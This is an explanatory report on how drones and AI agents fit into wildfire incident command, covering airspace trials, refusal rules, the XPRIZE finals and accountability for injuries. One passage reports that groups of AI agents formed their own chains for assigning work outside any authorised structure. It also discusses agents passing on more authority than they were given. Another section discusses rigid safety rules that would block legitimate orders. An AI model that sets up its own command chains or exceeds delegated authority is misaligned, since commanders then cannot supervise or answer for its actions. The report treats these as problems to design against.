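NASA began its Advanced Capabilities for Emergency Response Operations (ACERO) project in 2023, partly to let drones work at fires at night and in heavy smoke, when crewed aircraft can't fly and no aerial supervisor is overhead. Crews still share fire information mainly by voice, according to NASA's *ACERO Project Description*, updated in March 2026.

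*Integration and Testing of a UAS Airspace Management System* (Bakowski, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's first field trial of a suitcase-sized unit for drone crews. Before a flight, the operator uses a touchscreen to define a block of airspace by its edges, minimum and maximum height, start time and duration. The software compares the block with every other block it has on record and with the boundary of the fire's flight restriction. If it finds an overlap, it displays "Replan Required" and the operator moves the block. During the flight, it checks the drone's position against the block and sounds an alert if the drone leaves the block or stays too long.

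The researchers ran the trial with a simulated fire over two weeks in March 2025, in the hills near Salinas, California. They chose terrain that would block radio signals between the launch sites. A large drone carried a relay radio high enough to connect the units on the ground, and two smaller drones flew below it. In 11 runs, participants created 40 blocks of airspace, and drones flew in 37 of them. As planned tests, participants also submitted 19 overlapping blocks and 20 that broke the boundary, and the software detected them.

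An experienced firefighter acting as "Approver" verified that each block contained the planned flight, then gave permission by radio. This resembles a single authority for airspace, with software doing the comparison. In the overlap tests, the operator who filed second had to move. This is a kind of fixed priority, but it is doubtful for emergencies because a drone looking for a missing firefighter might have to plan around a routine mapping flight. Bakowski and colleagues don't describe a way for an urgent flight to displace an earlier one.

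In the most instructive test, operators submitted their blocks before the relay drone had taken off, so the units had no network. Each unit had data only on its own flights and could not verify that the airspace was free, so operators had to describe their blocks to the Approver by voice. A unit without a network should display "unknown" instead of "no conflict". The relay drone was also a single point of failure, because the other units would lose their shared picture of the airspace if it had to land.

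Even when the network was working, some updates arrived late, and some crewed aircraft did not appear on every unit. One participant complained that bad position data "creates uncertainty/affects decision making". Another pointed out that it is dangerous to find out late that a drone has left its block. The researchers were still looking for the causes when they published.

The results support the conclusion that the software catches conflicts between flights when it has current information about both. This is narrower than NASA's (2025) claim that the trial was a success and showed the system could work at an actual wildfire. Mountains and missing networks make current information hard to get, and ACERO's manager, Min Xue, told the same 2025 panel that connectivity was the hardest challenge. NASA staff set up the units for the participants, and a separate mission commander was responsible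 for keeping the aircraft apart, so the trial did not test whether the software could keep them apart by itself.

All eight people who rated the system's usability called it high or very high. That is encouraging for a prototype, but NASA's four-drone experiment showed that pilots' own ratings reveal little about problems they have missed. A stronger test would hide an aircraft from one unit and record how long that unit's operator took to notice.

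ACERO checks where and when drones fly. It would keep the county's foam drone from colliding with an ignition drone, but if the foam drone arrived 20 minutes later in its own block of airspace, it could still put out the burnout. The software would need the purpose of the flight in each block, and a list of purposes that conflict, to catch this.

### Orders from one machine to another

It is useful for machines to share plans, but they can use the same channel to direct each other. In 2026, investigators found that groups of AI agents had formed their own chains for assigning work outside any authorised structure (Simon, *The Crowd in the Machine*, 2026). An incident commander can't supervise such a chain or answer for it, so unity of command has to cover orders between machines as well as orders from people.

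Suppose the Forest Service's planning agent sends the county's foam drones a message at 7:30: "Move to the ridge and protect the radio mast." Even if the message is sensible and the Forest Service now shares command, drones that obey it will have two supervisors, and the county operator may learn of the change only when they leave the street. The ICS distinction between sharing information and assigning work applies to machines too, so the drones should treat the message as information and show it to their operator, who can ask the drone manager whether the branch wants them on the ridge.

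Some orders between machines are useful enough to allow in advance. When a camera drone's battery runs low, it could hand the rest of its search area to another drone in the same crew without troubling the operator. That needs a few conditions:

- Every order carries the name of the person whose authority it relies on, however many machines have passed it along.
- A machine can pass on only the task it has, with the same limits and the same expiry time or an earlier one.
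- The receiving machine confirms that the named person is in its own chain of command and still on duty.
- The operator can see the transfer and reverse it.

The second condition prevents an agent from passing on more authority than it was given. Without it, a drone allowed to search an area until 7:45 could hand that area to a second drone without setting an end time, and the search would continue after the person who ordered it had gone home.

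Changes of task are harder to keep visible among machines than among people. Crews on a fireground overhear each other on the radio, so a division supervisor may notice that someone else has redirected an engine. Machines can exchange hundreds of messages that nobody hears. Showing them all would overwhelm the operator, but a display could show only changes of task, such as "Drone 2 has taken over the north end from Drone 3". The software should also block circular transfers, in which two drones with low batteries keep handing the same area back and forth while neither searches it.

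## Refusing an order and acting without one

An order can come from the right supervisor through the right channel and still be dangerous. Firefighters can refuse such an order, and they may also have to act before anyone gives them an order. Agencies need rules for both situations that cover drones, because the rules they wrote for people only partly fit them.

### How firefighters turn down an assignment

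American wildland firefighters carry a pocket guide with a procedure headed "How to Properly Refuse Risk". Under this procedure, from NWCG (2025), anyone who thinks an assignment is unsafe must also look for a safe way to do it. A refusal, or "turn down", comes only when the firefighter can't do the job as given and can't negotiate an alternative. There are four accepted grounds:

- The assignment violates safe work practices.
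- Environmental conditions make the work unsafe.
- The firefighter lacks the necessary qualifications or experience.
- The equipment is defective.

Suppose that at 7:40 p.m. the operations section chief asks the relief crew to clear a strip of ground from a ridge down to the road. Working downhill towards a fire is hazardous, so NWCG requires the crew leader to scout the route first. The crew leader hasn't had time to do that, and offers to start at the road and work uphill instead. If the chief agrees, nobody has refused an order, but if the chief insists on the original plan, the crew leader can refuse it.

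A crew leader who refuses a job must tell the supervisor directly and document the reasons using standard safety checklists. The supervisor immediately notifies the safety officer or, if there isn't one, a section chief or the incident commander. The supervisor may offer the job to another crew, but must tell that crew that the first one turned it down and why. If the hazard remains, the person who refused should also file a written report.

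A turn down does not stop the operation. The next crew offered the assignment may already have scouted the route and could reasonably accept. Each crew therefore controls only the risks it takes itself. A crew that wants the work stopped has to persuade the safety officer or the commander.

### Grounds a machine can recognise

A drone's refusal is a response its designers chose in advance. Software can check some facts relevant to each of the four grounds, but it can easily miss others.

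| Ground | What software can check | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe practice | Distance from people it has located and from power lines on its map | A power line that fell ten minutes ago |
| Conditions | Wind, heat and visibility, compared with the aircraft's limits | Stronger wind at the target than at the drone |
| Lack of experience | Whether anyone has tested this software version in similar smoke and terrain | An unfamiliar scene that looks like a familiar one |
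| Defective equipment | Battery, motors and sensor self-tests | A dirty lens that still produces a plausible picture |

Defective equipment is the easiest ground for refusing an order for a machine to recognise, and lack of experience is probably the hardest. A firefighter who has never worked near a leaking gas tank knows they lack that experience, but a vision program may label the tank a water barrel with high confidence. The certainty score in Drone Response is one attempt to detect unfamiliar images, but an agency can't assume it will catch every case.

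NWCG warns that aerial drops onto power lines make electricity arc to the ground or to the towers, and it tells responders to treat every downed wire as live. A foam drone could refuse to drop near a mapped line, but it depends on someone on the ground to report a wire that has just come down.

The four grounds also have a different purpose for machines. A firefighter who turns down a job is usually protecting the crew's lives, whereas a commander may reasonably risk losing a drone to find a trapped person. A commander should therefore be able to overrule an objection that concerns only the drone's survival, provided the pilot agrees, since the pilot has legal authority over the flight. Objections about people on the ground should be much harder to overrule. Some warnings concern both. For example, a drone with a failing battery may fall on someone.

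The duty to tell the next crew is especially worth copying. If a drone refuses a drop, the operator can try a second drone within seconds, and the second drone's camera may miss a firefighter who was visible from the first. The software should attach the refusal and its reason to the order, so that the operator sees them before sending the order to any other drone.

### Warning, pausing and complying under protest

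The act, ask or refuse test determines whether a drone may act. In practice, the operator needs a wider range of responses, because many doubts are too small to justify stopping.

| Response | What the drone does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Carries on and reports a concern | The wind is near the aircraft's limit but still within it |
| Pause | Holds at a safe distance and asks for a fact | A firefighter's tracker has stopped reporting |
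| Comply under protest | States an objection, acts if the operator confirms, and records both | The foam will probably have little effect |
| Refuse | Keeps its load, gives the reason and offers an alternative | A firefighter is too close to the drop |

Complying under protest is appropriate when the disagreement is about whether an order will work. A crew leader might say that soaking a fence is a waste of water and then soak it anyway. The equivalent for a drone is to display a warning and carry out the order once a person has read the warning and overridden it. These warnings have to be rare, because an operator who sees one for every third order will soon override them without reading.

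A drone's refusal would be much more useful if the drone also followed NWCG's duty to propose an alternative. The software could offer to approach from the north in 40 seconds, once the firefighter has passed the engine, instead of just displaying "drop refused". Planning software can search for another position or time that satisfies the limits, but it is less likely to suggest that a hose crew would do the job better.

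A strict list of safe practices can also make an agent refuse the right order. At Mann Gulch in Montana in August 1949, a fire was about to overtake a crew of smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute in. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, lit a second fire in the grass ahead and told them to get into the burned patch. Nobody followed him. Dodge survived in the ashes, and 13 of the others died. His order contradicted what the men knew about escaping a fire, and a program that checked orders against standard practice would probably have rejected it too.

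The town's foam drones have a similar problem, because their ban on drops within 150 feet of a person applies "always". It would block a drop that a crew surrounded by flames had requested on its own position. The rule needs an exception, and the natural person to invoke it is the crew leader, who can see the flames and is asking on behalf of the people the foam would hit.

### When the drone arrives first

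Some American police departments respond to emergency calls by launching drones from rooftops that can reach a nearby scene in two or three minutes. Fire departments are beginning to do the same. *Aspen Fire to launch state-of-the-art fire drones* (Zander, 2026) reports that Aspen could start using its Seneca drones in 2027, and that they could help slow wildfires before firefighters arrive. People still fly the drones in training. At one session, Zander watched a volunteer firefighter control a drone about 10 by 12 feet in size while colleagues followed on an iPad.

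Under the Incident Command System (ICS), the first qualified person on the scene takes command, and the National Wildfire Coordinating Group's list for the first report from a fire includes establishing an incident commander. A drone with suitable sensors could supply much of the other information on that list, but it can't take command. A commander sets objectives, decides what risks other people will take, and answers to the official who delegated the authority. An agency has no way to hold a drone to those duties.

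The same guide tells leaders to show initiative by "taking action in the absence of orders". That advice is for people who have trained for the work, understand its purpose and can explain themselves afterwards, so it doesn't permit a drone to do whatever looks useful. The nearest equivalent for a drone is a standing order listing what it may do on arrival, which the fire chief approves before any fire starts. A duty officer at the dispatch centre could supervise the drone under that order until the first crew arrives.

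Observation is the safest thing to allow, provided the drone has permission to use the airspace. Reporting is nearly as safe if the software distinguishes what it has checked from what it hasn't. For example, a thermal camera can support a report of "no one visible outdoors" but not "no one at the property", because it can't see through walls.

Warnings need more care. A drone with a loudspeaker could play a recorded message to people its camera detects in the fire's path, saying that a fire is coming and from which direction. The message should not recommend a road unless a person has confirmed it is open. Alerts to a whole district should still go through officials.

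Suppression is the hardest action to justify without a person's approval. The heat may come from a barbecue, a farmer's planned burn or a strip of grass that another crew has lit on purpose. The duty officer can look at the picture while the drone is still flying to the target, so approval need not cause any delay. A chief might reasonably let a drone act alone over a fenced, unstaffed electrical yard if the power is off, but the chief should decide that for each site in advance.

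When the first officer arrives and takes command, the drone should start nothing new. It should send its map and a list of everything it has done, including how much foam it has dropped and where, then wait for an assignment.

### The XPRIZE Wildfire finals

In June 2026, three teams tried to find and put out fires near Nenana, Alaska, with no human intervention. They were finalists in the autonomous track of XPRIZE Wildfire, an $11 million competition. Each system had to keep watch for eight hours and respond to up to three small controlled fires, according to XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026). According to Mouallem's *How to win an XPRIZE*, the machines had ten minutes to find and extinguish a fire somewhere within 1,000 square kilometres, and had to leave alone decoy barbecues and campfires that university volunteers had lit.

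The distances alone made this difficult. If the area were a square, each side would be about 32 kilometres long, and a drone at the centre would be about 22 kilometres from a corner. To get there in ten minutes, it would have to average 134 kilometres an hour, with no time left to detect or fight the fire. A team could shorten these flights by spreading its drones over several launch sites.

All three systems sent an aircraft to check a suspected fire before attacking it. The table combines XPRIZE's descriptions with details from Dryad Networks (2026) and EcoPortal's *Durante una prueba, sistemas con drones autónomos vigilaron casi 400 millas cuadradas* (2026), which also lists the awards.

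| Team | First detection | Check | Attack | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | Infrared sensors on a tower, and aircraft watching from above | Infrared sensor on the attacking drone | Balls of fire retardant | $1.2 million, plus $1 million for detection |
| Dryad Networks | 170 ground sensors that detect gases from smouldering | Observation drone with an infrared camera | Drone carrying up to 100 litres of suppressant | $800,000 |
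| AURA Foresight | Cameras on raised platforms, looking for smoke | Small drone with thermal cameras and a laser rangefinder | A coordinated fleet of larger drones | $500,000 |

EcoPortal reports that all three teams succeeded at detection and two attacked a fire, but none put one out completely within the time limit. No team therefore won the grand prize, which XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation* had set at $3.5 million. Detection was not reliable either. Anduril won the detection bonus even though, according to Mouallem, it missed its first two fires and had less than two hours left when it chose to try a third time.

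Dryad Networks presents its own trial more favourably. In its announcement, the company says its sensors detected a fire within minutes and its drone "located and attacked" it without human involvement. Its chief executive calls extinguishing fires early "a reality", but the announcement doesn't say that the drone put out the test fire.

People had also made the most important decisions before the trials began, which were to put out the test fires and let the decoys burn. Staff from a university test centre managed the airspace, and volunteers stood ready to extinguish anything the machines missed. XPRIZE chose a remote site partly to avoid hazards on the ground, and wanted to evaluate the systems before anyone used them near towns. The finals are good evidence that machines can find a small fire and begin attacking it alone, but almost no evidence about whether a machine can detect when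 it should hold back because a resident is in the garden or a crew has lit the fire deliberately.

XPRIZE's account of Dryad's system gives the best argument for acting without waiting for a commander, which is that a drone can extinguish a fire that has just started but not an established one. A fire department that requires a commander on the scene before any drop may therefore lose most of the benefit of its drones. Having a duty officer watch from the dispatch centre instead would preserve much of that benefit.

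### Hierarchy and improvisation

How much freedom machines should have depends partly on an older dispute about how strictly to command people. Sociologists who study disasters have long argued that strict hierarchy works badly in some emergencies. Russell Dynes wrote in 1994 that emergency planners had borrowed a military model, which assumes that disasters produce chaos and that only command and control can restore order. Field research had found instead that people mostly behaved sensibly, helped each other and formed new groups to do work that no plan had covered. Dynes wanted planners to coordinate those efforts rather than command them.

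The evacuation of Lower Manhattan on September 11, 2001, is the critics' best-known example. Ferries, tugs and private boats carried several hundred thousand people off the island, although there was no plan for this. James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, who interviewed participants, found that many boat crews began on their own initiative. The Coast Guard then called for all available boats and helped coordinate them, without trying to direct every trip.

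Defenders of ICS reply that it is much more flexible than it looks on an organisation chart. Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts studied a large California fire department and reported in 2001 that commanders added and removed positions as an incident changed. People with the right expertise could make decisions whatever their rank. Supervisors also let crews improvise, as long as this served the overall goal and didn't endanger others. NWCG tells leaders to "improvise within the leader's intent". Defenders can also point to the California fires of 1970, when crews that picked their own tasks made coordination worse.

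Both sides have evidence, but it comes from different kinds of emergency. Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre examined nine disasters involving federal search-and-rescue teams and concluded in 2006 that ICS works best when its users belong to one community, find the work routine and deal with few new groups. The town's fire meets those conditions fairly well at 3 p.m. It meets them less well by 7:45, when it involves two agencies and a relief crew from another county. Suppose residents north of the town have also started wetting down their neighbours' roofs with farm pumps.

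Those residents have no position in ICS, so nothing in the drones' software directs the drones to help them. A critic of hierarchy would see this as the old mistake repeated in the software. The critic would want the residents to have the drones' fire map and the operator to be able to take their requests. The critic would also worry about what the drones do if the command post loses power and nobody is left to give orders.

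A defender of ICS would worry more about drones that act without orders. Supervisors give experienced crew leaders more freedom because they have worked with them and know how they think. Before giving a drone the same freedom, supervisors would have to test it on each task, and they might have to repeat the tests after a software update.

The two sides disagree less about sharing information than about physical action. ICS already lets people share information outside the chain of command, so giving the residents a map breaks no rule, although somebody should first remove anything private. For physical action, the success of human improvisation is weak evidence that machines should improvise. The boat captains in New York could see the harbour, talk to each other and judge what their own vessels could do, while a drone that found a new use for its foam would know far less about the people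 around it. The captains' success is still a good reason to let people redirect machines easily.

### A missing crew and twelve cabins

At 7:50 p.m. the wind turns and pushes the northern end of the fire towards twelve cabins in the national forest. About 20 people are staying there, and phone coverage is poor. At the same moment, a crew of four on the northern flank does not answer a second radio call.

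Only one camera drone is in the air, with a loudspeaker and 16 minutes of battery left. It could warn the cabins and fly home in 12 minutes, or search the crew's last known area and fly home in 14, but it can't do both. A sheriff's deputy is driving to the cabins and should arrive at 8:05. The fire is forecast to reach the cabins at 8:25.

Two fixed rules would each give an immediate answer, but neither takes account of the deputy. NWCG tells leaders to put the safety of their subordinates "above all other objectives", which favours the crew. There is a real case for this, since firefighters accept danger partly because they expect others to come looking for them. A rule to help the larger group would favour the cabins. The ICS ranking doesn't help here, because it puts life safety first and lives are at risk in both places.

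Fixed priorities work better when responders can observe the facts those priorities depend on. Under START, a common American method of triage (sorting casualties by urgency), a responder takes less than a minute to check whether a person can walk, breathe normally, maintain circulation and follow simple instructions. What the drone should do depends on whether the crew is trapped or has a flat radio battery, and nobody at the command post knows which.

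Triage rules can also change when a machine does the work. NWCG sorts threatened houses mainly by whether they have a safety zone, an area where a firefighter could survive without a fire shelter. If a house has none and the other hazards are severe, crews only check for people if time allows, then leave. A drone doesn't need a safety zone, so it could keep warning people in the cabins after crews had to withdraw, though it couldn't check the bedrooms for anyone still inside.

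The machine could instead make its own judgment by estimating how many lives each choice would save:

expected lives saved = people × chance they would die without the drone × chance the drone prevents it

Suppose the software estimates the crew's chance of dying at 10% and the drone's chance of preventing it at 40%. Searching for the crew would save 4 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.16 lives on average. For the cabins, where the deputy will probably arrive in time, suppose the figures are 2% and 30%. Warning them would save 20 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.12 lives on average, so the drone should search for the crew. But if the chance of dying at the cabins is 3% instead of 2%, warning them would save 0.18 lives, and the drone should do that instead.

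These figures are invented, and nobody at a fire could estimate the real risks to within one percentage point. In the AI4Fire tests, language models often misjudged how likely a fire was, even with weather data. The formula also gives every life equal weight and leaves out any special duty to the crew. That may be right, but it is a moral choice that an engineer would have made on the town's behalf.

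A commander may know facts that the software lacks, such as that the crew recently changed radio channels or that the deputy has had to stop for a fallen tree. The commander can also add options, for instance by asking the Forest Service to look for the crew with its mapping drone while the county's drone warns people in the cabins. Software that controls only the county's drones wouldn't generate that option.

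The drone can't wait long for an answer. If it hovers for two minutes, it will have 14 minutes of battery left, just enough for the search. After three minutes, it can only give the warning, whichever task the commanders would have chosen. Two commanders now share the role, so they need to agree in advance which of them will answer such a request.

It would be better for the commanders to settle this when they approve the evening's plan. They could decide that if a crew goes silent, the nearest camera drone looks for it, unless residents in the fire's path have no other warning coming. At 7:50 the software would follow that decision by sending the drone towards the crew and telling both commanders, who could redirect it. The drone would use its own judgment only for details such as which gully to search first.

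The ruling depends on the deputy's progress, so the software also needs to receive updates on it. If the deputy reports at 7:52 that the road is blocked, the condition is no longer met and the drone should turn towards the cabins. The dispatcher should also tell the deputy that nobody has warned the cabins from the air, because a deputy who assumes a drone has done so may stop on the way to close a road.

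## Who answers when something goes wrong

When a drone injures someone at a fire, somebody has to explain what happened, somebody may have to pay, and the fire service has to prevent a repeat. Those jobs often fall to different parties, and some of them, such as the companies that built the drone, are outside the chain of command.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Discussions of accountability usually start from a definition by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. He describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", which can be a supervisor, a court, a town council or anyone else entitled to demand an explanation. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to AI.

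*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) follows earlier work in dividing the accountability process into three phases. Suppose an engine crew leaves its post and a shed burns down. In the information phase, the crew leader reports what the crew did. In the debating phase, the operations section chief asks why nobody called before leaving, and the crew leader can defend the decision. In the judgment phase, the chief accepts the explanation, orders more training, or relieves the crew leader.

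Punishing the people responsible is one of four remedies that Cranefield and Oren take from research on public services. The others are correcting the error, compensating victims, and preventing a repeat of the failure. Cranefield and Oren treat learning as a main purpose of accountability, alongside control. They also warn that people who expect to justify themselves later tend to take fewer risks and resist change.

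Responsibility is broader than accountability. It can mean a duty to take care beforehand or blame afterwards, and it exists whether or not anyone asks questions. Legal liability is narrower, because it depends on what a court can order someone to pay or suffer. An incident commander may have to explain an accident without having done anything wrong, and a careless firefighter may be to blame but legally immune.

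### The Zurich field trials

The best evidence on how firefighters assign accountability for drones comes from University of Zurich researchers, who took drones to building-fire and forest-fire exercises with two Swiss volunteer fire brigades in autumn 2022. The trials had 95 participants, and the researchers conducted 50 interviews. *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (Li, Katsiuba et al., 2024) describes a system that communicated with firefighters through sound, lights and a graphical display. For example, a drone could point a beam of light at a victim.

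The firefighters believed the drones were autonomous, but people were secretly steering them. Researchers often use this method to study how people respond to a machine before it is finished. It also kept the exercises from depending on unproven flight software.

Firefighters found the lights and other visual signals adequate. The spoken instructions and the display caused information overload because crews were already listening to a radio and watching a fire. In *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones*, Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues also report that audio messages added to overload and confusion in their own field trials. Thai firefighters they interviewed often preferred updates from a dedicated human drone pilot. One coordinator in Thailand said automatic alerts could be ambiguous, so the team asked the pilot to confirm them before acting.

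In a second paper from the Zurich team, *Accountability in Autonomous Drone-Based Firefighting*, Katsiuba, Boos and colleagues (2025) used Bovens's definition of accountability to analyse two field trials. They found substantial uncertainty about who was accountable, for two reasons. The drone had no clear place in the hierarchy, so people were confused about whom to hold accountable for it, and new ways of interacting with a drone raised further accountability questions.

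If a drone is equipment, its operator has to explain what it did. But when a drone tells a firefighter to go left around a building, it sounds like a supervisor. If the firefighter obeys and gets hurt, the firefighter may blame the drone, the operator may say the drone was only giving information, and the crew leader may not have heard the instruction. An agency could prevent some of this confusion by limiting drones to factual messages ("fire on the right side") and leaving instructions to the crew leader.

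Li and colleagues expect drones to move firefighters towards supervising and making decisions, and think the structure and content of training may have to change. Katsiuba and colleagues recommend ways to introduce drones without undermining accountability. Boonyard and colleagues focus more on equipment design. They suggest short, prioritised alerts in noisy places, a clear display of what the system is doing, and countdown timers that help an operator judge when to take control.

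Trials of this size are useful for discovering problems but poor for measuring how common they are. If one firefighter in 20 had a particular worry, interviews with 50 randomly chosen firefighters would have about a 92% chance of uncovering it. But two volunteer brigades aren't a random sample, and people who train together probably share opinions. The exercises also had no real victims, so participants could discuss accountability without fearing for their own jobs. Because people steered the drones, the trials provide little evidence of how firefighters would react to mistakes by real autonomous software.

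### The drop at 6:15

Suppose the foam that fell on the woodpile at 6:15 p.m., under the outgoing operator's old approval, knocked down a firefighter from the relief crew, who broke a shoulder. Suppose also that the operations section chief hadn't told the air operations branch about the relief crew, and that the county had kept the manufacturer's default settings.

| Who | What they did | Their defence | What a reviewer should ask |
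|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing operator | Approved the drop at 5:50 | Nobody was near the woodpile then | Why did the handover briefing leave out the approval? |
| Incoming operator | Took over the drones at 6:00 | The screen didn't list approved drops | Was the drone's camera picture open at 6:15? |
| Operations section chief | Sent the relief crew at 6:10 | Had no reason to expect a drop | Who was supposed to warn the branch? |
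| Branch director | Left the area open for drops until 8 p.m. | Other parts of the strip still needed foam | Could the branch see where ground crews were? |
| Incident commander | Took command at 6:00 | Nobody mentioned pending drops | Did the handover checklist cover machines? |
| County | Allowed approvals without an expiry time | Followed the manufacturer's defaults | Did anyone rehearse a change of operator? |
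| Manufacturer | Let the software treat the area as empty | Warned buyers that heat can hide people | Why didn't the software report "unknown"? |
| Vision model's developer | Supplied the model that missed the crew | Sold it for general use | Did its tests include people near burning wood? |

Each of these defences is at least plausible. Nguyen and colleagues call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that responsibility becomes diffuse. They list it with three other barriers to accountability: dismissing harm as a software bug, blaming a convenient scapegoat, and claiming the benefits of a system while denying responsibility for its harm.

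The parties also answer to different forums. The operators answer to the drone manager and, for flight safety, to the FAA. The incident commander answers to the official who delegated authority, and the county answers to its voters. The manufacturer answers mainly to its customers and the courts. Unless someone brings these inquiries together, each forum may accept a reasonable explanation from the party that answers to it and never find out how the approval stayed in force after the handover.

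### Is there a responsibility gap?

A responsibility gap occurs when harm is done and no person fairly bears responsibility for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004, arguing that people can't fairly be blamed for a learning machine whose behaviour they can neither predict nor control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four such gaps, and Longo (2026) uses their division in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report for STEADFAST. STEADFAST is a Dutch project that is developing teams of people and drone swarms for soldiers and emergency services.

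| Gap | What is missing | At the woodpile |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom others can fairly blame | Several people made small mistakes, none of them clearly reckless |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain the decision | Nobody can say exactly why the vision model missed the crew |
| Public accountability | An explanation to citizens from a public body | The county can give one if it gets the manufacturer's records |
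| Active responsibility | A person aware, able and motivated to prevent the harm | Nobody had the job of cancelling old approvals |

The most serious gap here is in active responsibility, and it existed before the fire began. The county could have avoided it, since it was foreseeable that operators would change shifts while drones were refilling, and an expiry time is a simple setting. The firefighter's injury is therefore a weak example of harm for which nobody is responsible, even though no individual did anything terrible.

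A stronger example would be a drop in which the approval was fresh, the operator had checked the picture, and the vision model failed in a way that careful testing had never revealed. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame, as when a sound-looking tree falls on a firefighter. Fire services respond to such accidents by compensating the victim, investigating, and changing their practice if they can. An unpredictable machine needs the same arrangements, but an agency that knows its software is unpredictable also has a duty to limit where that software operates.

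Military lawyers take a similar view of the law. According to the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?*, international humanitarian law binds a commander who uses a drone swarm exactly as it binds one who orders an artillery strike. The difficulty is practical rather than legal. In the woodpile case, too, the hard part is establishing who knew what at 6:15.

### The moral crumple zone

Even when many people share responsibility for a failure, blame may fall on the person nearest the machine, however little control that person had. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this tendency. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

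In a frequently discussed case, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention, but also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and failing to supervise its drivers. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Because Vasquez did have a duty to watch the road, the case is a better example of blame concentrating on one person than of an innocent person being blamed.

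The incoming operator at the woodpile had a better excuse. Longo cites four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and suitable intentions. The operator could have stopped the drone, and we can assume they were alert and meant well. But they didn't know about the approval, so they had no reason to look at that drone rather than the other four. Blaming them because their name was on the control station at 6:15 would be unfair, and it would leave the handover procedure unchanged.

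Firefighters may blame the crew on board. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) asked 34 fire service personnel who would be mainly responsible if a self-driving ambulance had an accident. Under each of the survey's two driving conditions, 18 chose the crew. Even if the group were representative, a sample this small would be consistent with a true share of about 37% to 69%. One participant said they wouldn't use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash.

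An agency that buys drones and holds its operators responsible for everything the software does may find that qualified people refuse the job or fly every drone by hand, which gives up the advantages of autonomy.

### Who would pay in California

If the town and the county are in California, the state's Government Claims Act usually requires them to pay when their employees' negligence at work injures someone. But section 850.4 of the Government Code protects public agencies and their employees from liability for injuries caused in fighting fires or resulting from the condition of firefighting equipment. This would probably protect the town, the county, both operators and the incident commander, whether the cause was a bad decision or a defective drone.

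The section makes an exception for some motor vehicle accidents, which is why someone hit by a fire engine on its way to a call may be able to sue. California's Vehicle Code defines a vehicle as something that moves people or property on a highway, so the exception probably doesn't cover a drone.

An agency can also forfeit its immunity if it doesn't raise it as a defence in time. The California Supreme Court ruled this way in *Quigley v. Garden Valley Fire Protection District* (2019), in which a Forest Service firefighter sued after a water truck ran over her while she slept at a fire's base camp.

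The injured firefighter would still receive workers' compensation through their own employer without having to prove fault. In return, employees generally can't sue their employer for negligence. A resident hit by the same foam would have no such insurance and would probably have to seek compensation from someone other than the fire agencies.

That leaves the manufacturer, because section 850.4 protects public agencies but not their suppliers. Under California's product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The resident could argue that software that treats an unseen area as empty is defectively designed, or that the manufacturer's warnings were inadequate. The manufacturer would reply that the county chose to let approvals run indefinitely. A jury could divide the fault among them, although the resident might never collect the county's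 share.

The vision model's developer is harder to hold liable. A company that supplies a component is generally liable if the component is defective or if the company played a substantial part in designing the finished product. Courts also haven't fully settled when software counts as a product. A model built into a drone is easier to treat as part of a product than a general-purpose model that the manufacturer accesses over the internet.

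Since January 2026, a California statute (AB 316) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, so none of these companies could use that defense. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the injury, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was mostly at fault. The statute closes the responsibility gap in law, but it doesn't remove the fire agencies' immunity.

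The county made the decision that mattered most but probably owes the resident nothing, so a lawsuit is a weak way to make the county improve. Accountability has to come from elsewhere, such as a public report, the elected board of supervisors, or a contract in which the county promises the manufacturer to use safe settings.

### One named person for each action

The simplest response is to keep one named person answerable for everything a machine does. This fits incident command well because every resource already has a supervisor. It also counters the problem of many hands. Someone who knows they will have to explain a drop has a reason to check it, and an injured firefighter knows whom to ask.

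The person named as responsible for a machine may be blamed for failures they had little control over. An agency can reduce this risk by naming who is responsible for each decision instead. The outgoing operator would answer for approving the drop at 5:50, the branch director for leaving the area open, and a named county official for the rule that approvals never expire. The incoming operator would answer for how they supervised the drones after 6:00, but not for an approval that nobody had shown them.

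It also helps to separate explaining what happened from taking the blame. The incoming operator should have to explain what they saw and did, because nobody else can. A fire service could require that explanation whenever a drone causes harm, but discipline only people who had the information and power to prevent it.

Severe consequences can discourage people from taking responsibility or explaining what happened. Four firefighters died in the Thirtymile Fire in Washington state in July 2001. Federal prosecutors charged their crew boss, Ellreese Daniels, with involuntary manslaughter, and in 2008 he pleaded guilty to two lesser counts of making false statements. The prosecution alarmed wildland firefighters, many of whom said it made them less willing to serve as incident commander. It also gave witnesses in later investigations a reason to say less. A remote operator who fears prosecution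 for a program's mistake would have much the same reason to say less.

### Duties across the organisation

Longo wants organisations to assign duties explicitly by role, from the people who design a system to those who review its use. Longo argues that operators can exercise only as much judgment as the display, training and procedures allow. For example, if a map merges conflicting sensor readings into one green square, the operator won't know there is a conflict to question.

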